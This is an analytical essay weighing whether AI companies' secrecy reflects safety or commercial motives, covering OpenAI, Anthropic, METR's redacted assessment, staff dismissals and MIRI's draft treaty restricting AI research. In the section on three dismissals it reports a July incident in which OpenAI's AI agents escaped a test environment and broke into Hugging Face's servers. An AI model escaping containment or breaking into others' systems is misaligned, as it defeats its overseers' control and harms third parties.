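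He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, but that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

The email does well on the constancy test. Sutskever gave a safety reason for secrecy in private, three years before OpenAI set up a commercial arm and before it had anything to sell, so he did not invent the reason later to please investors. His audience mattered, since Musk had helped start OpenAI because he was worried about AI, and people tend to tell a funder what the funder already believes. Still, founders who thought the danger was nonsense would have had little need to discuss it among themselves.

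In his remark about recruitment, Sutskever associated openness with the company's interest and secrecy with safety, which reverses the usual assumption about motives. When good researchers expected to publish, a closed laboratory would have had trouble hiring them, so secrecy would have been a sacrifice. The sacrifice is much smaller now that most leading companies restrict publication.

The email also comes closer than most of the evidence to showing concealment. OpenAI told the public in December 2015 that it would share its work, but by January its founders were agreeing that this should not last. OpenAI did not make this public until April 2018, when it said in its Charter that it was publishing most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future. For about 27 months, people who joined or praised OpenAI for its openness did not know that its leaders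 meant to reduce it. That was less than candid, but the founders had a safety reason for planning to share less, and the selfish part of their plan was staying open for a while.

In 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI, the company quoted the email in a public reply to him to show that he had never expected it to give AGI away. The quotation in the reply's main text ends just before the remark about recruitment, but a note reproduces the emails.

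When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it had a successful product and several competitors. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gave both competition and safety as reasons for leaving out the model's size, the hardware, the data and the training method. That month, Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important reason for the moment, though he expected safety to matter more as models grew more powerful.

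A company planning a rival model could use the number of parameters in GPT-4, but few misusers could. OpenAI also said it would give further details to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against scientific openness. That would satisfy the test of trusted outsiders if OpenAI did it thoroughly, but the public can't easily check. The evidence on the GPT-4 decision favours self-interest as the motive, and the best evidence is the chief scientist's own statement. He said it openly, so the case doesn't support the claim that OpenAI was hiding its motive.

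### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic wrote in its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* that it rarely publishes capabilities research. This statement is almost no evidence of motive, because a company with no fear of AI would also keep such work from its competitors.

The essay contains better evidence, which favours prudence as the motive. Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, which became one of the fastest-growing products in history. Anthropic began to offer Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic was a small company that may not have been able to serve millions of users, and nobody had known how popular a chatbot would be. But it still gave up a chance to be first, which a purely commercial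 start-up would have been unlikely to do.

In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on a document for investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. A company that believes this has a strong commercial reason to keep its methods secret. But someone who dreads a race between AI companies could sincerely make the same prediction. We therefore can't tell from it whether the rule against publishing capabilities research has a safety motive or a commercial one.

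Three years later, Anthropic held back a much stronger model. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release. It gave access to selected organisations so they could repair their own systems first, and promised up to $100 million in free use. The organisations included Google and Microsoft, which sell competing AI products.

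Critics, including LeCun, called the alarm hype. Their argument was reasonable, since the announcement made the model sound extraordinary while few people could try it. OpenAI had faced the same complaint over GPT-2. The security company AISLE objected more specifically that small open models also detected some of the flaws Anthropic had featured, when given the pieces of code that contained them.

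Recognising a flaw in a short extract is much easier than finding it in millions of lines of code and then writing a working attack. Britain's AISI tested Mythos Preview independently and found it was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. The network had no active defenders, but the result shows that Anthropic had not made up the model's hacking ability.

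The restricted release of Mythos Preview does reasonably well on most of the tests for a safety motive. Anthropic gave up sales of its best model to the general public, and it shared the model with outsiders, including some rivals, who could use it for defence. Anyone who calls the restriction pure hype also has to explain why a company would ration a product after persuading people to want it. One possible explanation is a shortage of computing power, since a company that can't serve a large model to everybody loses less by restricting it. Anthropic also gained valuable publicity. On balance, the case favours prudence, though evidence that Anthropic lacked the chips for a wider release would weaken it considerably.

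### The redacted assessment of Anthropic's research

METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is a harder case. Despite Anthropic's heavy redactions, METR could publish its answer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

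They could also describe some of the evidence:

- Scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.
- METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and called this judgement substantially uncertain.

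The material Anthropic redacted included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists among METR's main conclusions that it saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Outsiders can't check that conclusion because Anthropic redacted the relevant details.

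A rival that knew where Anthropic's research was getting stuck, and which improvements had helped most, would know where to put its own people. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions, that the details could speed up other developers, is therefore plausible. But it fits both a safety motive and a commercial one, so we can't tell the motive from the redactions alone.

Anthropic's treatment of METR is more informative. The evaluators held about 15 interviews and saw data on tests, computing power and staff numbers. A year earlier, Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). An outsider with both versions can see what the company cut and judge whether the cuts match the reason it gives. A company using secrecy only to hide its faults would have good reason not to allow this.

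However, METR has to stay on good terms with the companies it examines. It acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. One team member had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review their work. METR was commendably open about both problems, but the public still depends on a small group of people whom Anthropic can shut out.

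Another episode in the same assessment looks worse for Anthropic. The company and METR had planned to check how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Knowing that Anthropic used, say, 5% or 30% of its computing power for safety would not help competitors build a better model, though detailed figures might reveal its total resources. A low share would embarrass a company that says it puts safety first. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, such as difficulty deciding which experiments count as safety, but self-interest seems the more likely explanation.

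The other episode concerns Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR saw. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a true factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures, and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

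Anthropic's public statement was not false, and it matched the company's best guess. But it left out how close that guess was to the threshold, and that the company thought it might already have crossed it. Disclosing this would have been awkward for Anthropic but would not have given rivals a method to copy. In its favour, Anthropic then showed the private version to an evaluator and let the evaluator describe the difference in public, neither of which a company determined to hide the figure would have done.

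The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for the unredacted assessment on 27 November. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, writing that the redacted information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other developers. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was continuing to assess.

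Anthropic mentioned only other developers in the reason it gave METR, but put commercial sensitivity first in its later reply to Parliament. The emphasis changed, but the two explanations don't contradict each other, since the company had already said elsewhere that it withholds some information for commercial reasons.

Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy by 11 December. He said that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. That doesn't follow, because a company that feared a race would also keep the information from its rivals. His request is more useful, because Members of Parliament don't train language models. If Anthropic's only worry is helping rivals, a confidential copy would mostly avoid that.

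Some risk of a leak would remain, but Anthropic could reduce it by letting members read the document in a guarded room without taking copies. If it refused even that, fear of a race would be a much less convincing explanation for its secrecy.

### OpenAI publishes its training record

Less than three weeks after METR's assessment appeared, OpenAI made the opposite choice about similar information. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports measurements of how well OpenAI's models predict text at the end of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, but thought the urgent need for shared safety measures mattered more.

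At each step, the model assigns a probability p to the piece of text that actually comes next, and its loss is −log p. The loss is zero if the model gave that text a probability of 1. The average loss over a whole text is called log-perplexity. A perplexity of 3 means that the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely options.

OpenAI tested its models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used the results for 13 models to calculate how the pace of improvement had changed. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it.

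METR's staff took two days to do this calculation. Outsiders had argued for years about whether pretraining had stopped producing improvements, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures as "great and rare transparency" that helped answer the question.

OpenAI did give up some commercial advantage by publishing. Experience with GPT-3 suggests that one of the most useful things a rival can learn is that an approach works, and OpenAI had just announced that pretraining was working better than ever. But it kept its methods secret, so rivals would know that the improvements were possible without knowing how to achieve them.

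The disclosure also benefited the company. A steep curve impresses investors and possible recruits. OpenAI's head, Altman, said he hoped the field could agree on common limits, and a company that proposes how to measure a limit has some influence over whom it will restrain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for the disclosure but pointed out that perplexity covers only pretraining. OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Most of the company's progress in those years came from later stages of training, which a limit on perplexity would have missed.

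Mowshowitz also warned that scores from different companies are hard to compare, because the companies split text into pieces differently and train on different data. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubted this, but noted that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small.

OpenAI's decision to publish the curve is moderate evidence of prudence. Rivals could use the curve, and OpenAI gave a safety reason for publishing it when it could just as easily have cited safety as a reason to say nothing. The evidence would be stronger if the curve had made OpenAI look weak.

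OpenAI and Anthropic both cited safety to justify opposite decisions about how much of their progress to reveal, which is awkward for both companies. Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspected that the redacted part of METR's assessment contains Anthropic's own perplexity scores, though he had no inside information. If he is right, it is harder for Anthropic to argue that such scores are too dangerous to release, because OpenAI was willing to publish them. Anthropic could still make that argument about details of bottlenecks and algorithms, which OpenAI did not publish either.

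Mowshowitz called on Anthropic, Google and the other leading developers to publish their scores, even if the numbers can be compared only between models from the same company. If Anthropic thinks perplexity is a poor measure, he wants it to explain why and name a better one. Anthropic's response would help outsiders judge its motives, because it would give away less by publishing now that OpenAI has done so.

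### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI published the loss data, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers. The newspaper said they had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, which it did not name. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

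OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who described their dismissals in a letter to the company's safety oversight groups. Chan (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

Korbak said OpenAI told him that the problem was the way he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details.

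Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed that OpenAI had fired all three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". They feared that how the company talked about the dismissals had discouraged other employees from disagreeing openly about safety. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

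OpenAI answered on 9 October that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and added that the company could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It did not say publicly what the information was.

The two accounts overlap more than they seem to. Korbak talked to METR at OpenAI's request, but he may still have shared something that the company's rules did not allow. Such a rule can be reasonable. Conjecture, which fears AI as much as anyone, also promised to fire people who deliberately leaked its secrets. But a company could also use a vague rule about sensitive information to punish employees for being too frank with an investigator, and outsiders would see the same rule in either case.

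The timing doesn't show why OpenAI dismissed the three employees. METR had already published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August, so the dismissals did not prevent that investigation. But they may make other employees more guarded when evaluators ask questions, which would make outside review less useful even if OpenAI had a good reason for all three dismissals.

The public evidence isn't enough to decide this case. The test of embarrassment would probably decide it if someone could see what the researchers shared. If they sent METR training methods or customers' data, OpenAI's explanation is credible. If they sent evidence of safety failures that no competitor could use, the researchers' own explanation is much more likely. OpenAI could let an independent lawyer compare the messages with its written policy and publish only a conclusion.

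## Proposals to restrict AI research by law

MIRI's staff have published a draft treaty that would make some AI research illegal, which shows that MIRI wants to slow the spread of knowledge about AI. Outsiders have to guess at the motives in other cases, such as why Anthropic redacted METR's findings or why OpenAI dismissed three researchers. If one group voluntarily keeps a method secret, a rival may still find it within months, but a ban that every country enforced would stop the rival from looking.

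In their 2025 book for a wide audience, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction. Among other measures, they want governments to stop people from publishing research into more efficient AI techniques. MIRI's 2018 policy had restricted only what MIRI itself released.

### What the draft treaty would ban

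Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI's Technical Governance Team put this idea into legal language in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft published in November 2025. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades.

Much of the treaty is about hardware. The draft would ban any new training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek's R1 took about four times that many. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility.

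Article VIII restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable, or dramatically reduce the computing power it needs
- ways of training AI outside monitored facilities, for example on computers in many different places
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or banned. Researchers could continue with controlled work if their government monitored it and let the body review it. Governments would have to prevent banned work and stop people from assisting or sharing it, which explicitly includes funding, teaching and publishing it.

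The draft permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. People could keep using existing services such as ChatGPT, and could train small models without asking for permission.

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think it is necessary because better algorithms would undermine any limit on computing power. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years and would then no longer be monitored, and eventually a home computer would be enough. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone may have reduced the number of operations by a factor of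 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

The ban would not have to work perfectly. If research continued secretly at half its former pace, the same hundredfold fall would take more than eight years.

### Who would decide and who would check

Representatives of the member countries would staff a Research Controls division, which would interpret the categories and answer researchers' questions. It could also revise the definitions as technology changed. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, an Executive Council would oversee the technical body and could veto its decisions. The council's only members at first would be the United States and China.

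Under Article IX, each country would have an agency to keep in touch with researchers working near the restricted topics, punish violations and give people a secure way to report restricted discoveries they had made by accident. To check on each other, countries could interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could get asylum, and companies could not use confidentiality agreements to silence them.

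Scher and colleagues think restricting AI research is feasible because few people can do the most important work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, and say many people believe that only hundreds are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. However, millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues admit in their draft that a few people developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers might escape notice.

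AI systems that do research would be another problem. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they thought it was not obvious that existing models could substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. They warned that if this changed, governments would need more invasive controls on how people used models, as well as on training. A year later METR guessed that AI was behind most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Interviews and employment records would miss much of that work, so a treaty signed now would probably have to be more intrusive than the draft.

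### The "born secret" precedent

The draft's main precedent for restricting knowledge is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act made information about atomic weapons, fissionable material and nuclear power secret by default, unless a new Atomic Energy Commission decided that publishing it would not harm national security. People call this the "born secret" doctrine because an idea can be secret from the moment somebody has it, even if that person has never worked for the government.

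American courts have never settled whether the doctrine violates the constitutional right to free speech. They had a chance in 1979, when the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from revealing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

It is hard to say how much secrecy delayed other countries' nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. Spies had given it details of the American design, but it still had to obtain uranium and build reactors. British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project and knew many of its secrets. The 1946 Act ended most of that cooperation, and Britain did not test a bomb until 1952, partly because it did not decide to build one until 1947. Both cases suggest that the need to obtain materials and build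 factories caused much of the delay.

Secrecy also had drawbacks. The 1946 rules covered nuclear power as well as bombs, and Congress had to loosen them in 1954 so that private companies could build a civilian industry. The United States had also shut out an ally that had helped it.

In one respect, knowledge matters more in AI than it did for the bomb. A better bomb design can save plutonium but can't replace it, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs. This supports MIRI's view that limits on hardware are not enough. But AI knowledge is also much harder to contain. In 1946 most of the secrets of the bomb came from a single government project, while companies and universities in many countries already know how to train language models. A researcher can also test a new algorithm on a small scale with rented computers, which nobody could do with a bomb.

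Cryptography may be a better comparison, since it is mathematics with many commercial uses and needs no rare materials. The United States controlled it as a military technology until 1996, and Scher and colleagues say this held back its development and use by private companies. In the early 1970s, British intelligence staff discovered public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, and told nobody outside government. American academics published the idea in 1976. Secrecy delayed public-key encryption by only a few years, and people now rely on it whenever they shop or bank online.

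### What officials may have told Andreessen

Andreessen's story about classified mathematics suggests that government officials have already considered classifying AI in a similar way. In March 2024 he posted a thought experiment that treated AI like the atomic technology of 1943, then called every part of it absurd. "AI isn't nukes, it's math," he wrote, according to Fortune (2024). TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reports that he met Biden administration officials two months later.

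That July, Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz explained on a podcast why they were endorsing Donald Trump. They said they had told the Biden administration that regulating AI as a technology, rather than its uses, might mean banning some kinds of mathematics. In what Andreessen called a "verbatim" account of the reply, quoted in Fortune, officials said they could treat mathematics as they had treated nuclear physics and "classify any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction".

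Andreessen also told the podcaster Joe Rogan that officials had advised him not to fund AI start-ups, because the government would control two or three large companies and nobody else could succeed. The Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring* quotes this version of his account.

Altman disputed the claim about competition. Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* confirms that he discussed AI regulation on the journalist Bari Weiss's podcast. According to TechCrunch, he said he had been in meetings with the administration and other companies but had never heard of a plan to let only a few companies build AI. OpenAI would have benefited from such a plan, so Altman had a reason to deny it. He may also have attended different meetings. His reported denial does not mention the remark about mathematics,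 so it neither confirms nor refutes it.

No recording, document or named official has confirmed the remark. According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), Sacks replied "True" when a video of Andreessen's account resurfaced in March 2026, and added that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic. But Sacks had not worked for the Biden administration, so his agreement is not independent evidence.

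Andreessen also had interests at stake. He invests in start-ups and gave at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* argues that his real complaint was not about policy. He may still have reported the conversation accurately.

Even if he did, the official was responding to Andreessen's own argument about mathematics, and he was describing something alarming that the government could do, not something it planned to do. The Biden administration's known policy was different. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes its executive order, which told AI companies to test their models and share the results with the government before release. Such a rule gives officials more information but doesn't stop anyone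 from publishing a paper.

In a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), Horowitz writes that keeping AI secrets was "always a delusion" because Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals. An employee's nationality is not evidence of a leak. But if he is right that AI secrets can't be kept, classifying the mathematics would mainly have stopped law-abiding researchers from discussing it, rather than making the research vanish as the official supposedly promised it would.

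### Limits on models and limits on knowledge

Recent political arguments about restricting AI mostly concern who may have powerful models or the chips to train them. The table separates these restrictions from limits on what people may discover or tell each other.

| Restriction | Who wants it or imposed it | What it directly limits |
|---|---|---|
| No research into more efficient training, and no publishing or teaching of it | Scher and colleagues | Knowledge |
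| Secrecy by default for nuclear information | The United States, from 1946 | Knowledge |
| No very large training runs | Scher and colleagues | Building new models |
| No sales of advanced chips to China | Amodei | Building new models |
| Action against large-scale distillation | Amodei | Copying a model's abilities |
| Compulsory safety tests | Amodei | Release of models that fail |
| No foreign access to Anthropic's newest models | The United States, in June 2026 | Use of a finished model |

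In July 2026 technology leaders published competing proposals, which Axios compared. On 14 July Hassabis proposed a standards body, funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government, that would test models before release. Testing would be voluntary at first but might become compulsory. On 24 July Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, argued that open models give American developers and people defending computer systems more tools. On 27 July Amodei published his requests for compulsory tests and limits on chips and distillation. The next day Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued that putting "personal superintelligence" in everyone's hands would protect people from a few powerful companies and governments.

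Huang was therefore not replying to Amodei, though their proposals conflict. Amodei did not object to harmless open models, so the dispute is about models that would fail a safety test. Such a test could show that a model was good at breaking into computers, but not whether attackers or defenders would gain more if everyone had the model, which is Huang's concern. It also wouldn't address Zuckerberg's fear, because a company that couldn't release a dangerous model might still use it.

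None of Amodei's three proposals would stop a scientist from publishing a new training method. The proposals could still keep some knowledge from spreading, because outsiders can study a model's internal workings only if they have its weights.

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition the same day as Zuckerberg's post, asking the American government to create international tools for deliberately slowing AI development if it began to advance beyond human control. Altman said OpenAI researchers had helped shape the petition. It shows that many people outside MIRI also want to slow AI, at least in an emergency, though they may not want to ban papers.

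The Trump administration later chose a voluntary scheme in which companies can submit models up to 30 days before release. The scheme reportedly excludes open models. Officials use classified tests to measure how well the submitted models can hack. Techdirt reports that this secrecy has left small start-ups and outside researchers unsure how the government is handling the risks. A policy about access can therefore also keep the public from learning how officials decide what is dangerous.

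LeCun's line "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no" was also about access. He was criticising an American national security order that had just led Anthropic to halt access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, as Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) reported on 13 June. In TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026), he describes the ban as a tool of power. He was not talking about MIRI or researchers who keep their findings private.

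The government wanted tighter limits on access to Anthropic's Mythos model than the company did. In May, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from about 50 companies to 120, according to Platformer.

LeCun's principle would apply more directly to Article VIII, which would stop people from publishing and teaching what they know. *Yann LeCun, padrino de la IA* (Alcolea, 2026, in Spanish) reports that LeCun accuses people of medieval obscurantism if they block an AI because they believe it is dangerous. The accusation therefore applies even to people whose fear is sincere.

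### Does an open proposal answer the charge of malice?

MIRI's openness about its proposal mostly answers the charge of malice. Malice in this dispute requires a concealed motive, and Scher and colleagues at MIRI published their aim, their reasons and the full text of the treaty they want. They also listed drawbacks that an opponent could use against them: the treaty would give up some benefits of AI and America's technological lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse.

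MIRI has no AI product that the treaty would protect. It could gain attention and donations from a dramatic proposal, but the treaty would give power to the US and Chinese governments. A critic could still accuse MIRI of wanting influence, but would need evidence beyond the proposal itself.

This answer applies only to the people who made the proposal. We can't infer from MIRI's openness why Anthropic redacts its research data, for example. A well-intentioned proposal can also have bad effects. Under the treaty, companies could keep selling their existing models while newcomers could not train anything comparable. This would protect today's leading companies from new competitors, though it would also stop those companies from building better models.

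### Objections about liberty and science

Researchers would often struggle to know what the law allowed. The draft restricts work that would "materially advance" progress towards superintelligence, but permits work on particular applications. Suppose a hospital's researchers find a way to train a cancer-detection model with a tenth of the data. If the method also works for language models, publishing it could help someone build a more powerful general-purpose AI. The Research Controls division would have to decide whether the law allowed the work, and could later change its definitions, so a cautious researcher might avoid the subject.

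The restrictions could also spread to other fields. Scher and colleagues want them to be narrow and hope they will do negligible damage outside AI. But they would leave open restricting other routes to superintelligence, including brain-inspired AI and connectomics (the mapping of connections between brain cells). This follows from their argument and would address Byrnes's worry about neuroscience, but a law about computer programs might then eventually limit what scientists could publish about the brain.

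Scher and colleagues say penalties may have to be severe enough to deter people, and suggest that governments consider extending the idea of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence to everyone's detriment. Scientists accepted milder limits in 1975, when biologists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed to voluntary guidelines that ruled out some especially dangerous experiments with DNA. But a rule against an experiment leaves people free to discuss the theory behind it, while Article VIII would sometimes restrict that discussion too.

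Governments could also misuse a system that tracks researchers and computing power. Scher and colleagues reply that the current path is more dangerous, because a superintelligence that obeyed its makers might give one to ten people control over the most powerful technology in history. They propose shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards.

Their comparison is weaker than it looks, because they don't expect anyone to build an obedient superintelligence soon. They mainly fear that a superintelligence would obey nobody and that everyone would die. If that is likely, it justifies a great deal of surveillance, with or without the argument about tyranny. If it is very unlikely, governments would be giving themselves permanent powers over science to prevent it.

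The treaty might also slow the alignment research that is supposed to make it unnecessary. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have spent years solving problems and experts agree that their methods work. But the international body would keep the details of its own tests of new models secret by default. According to MIRI, its director could release them only if this was necessary to reduce the risk of extinction. Alignment researchers outside the body would then have less evidence to learn from and fewer chances to find the body's mistakes.
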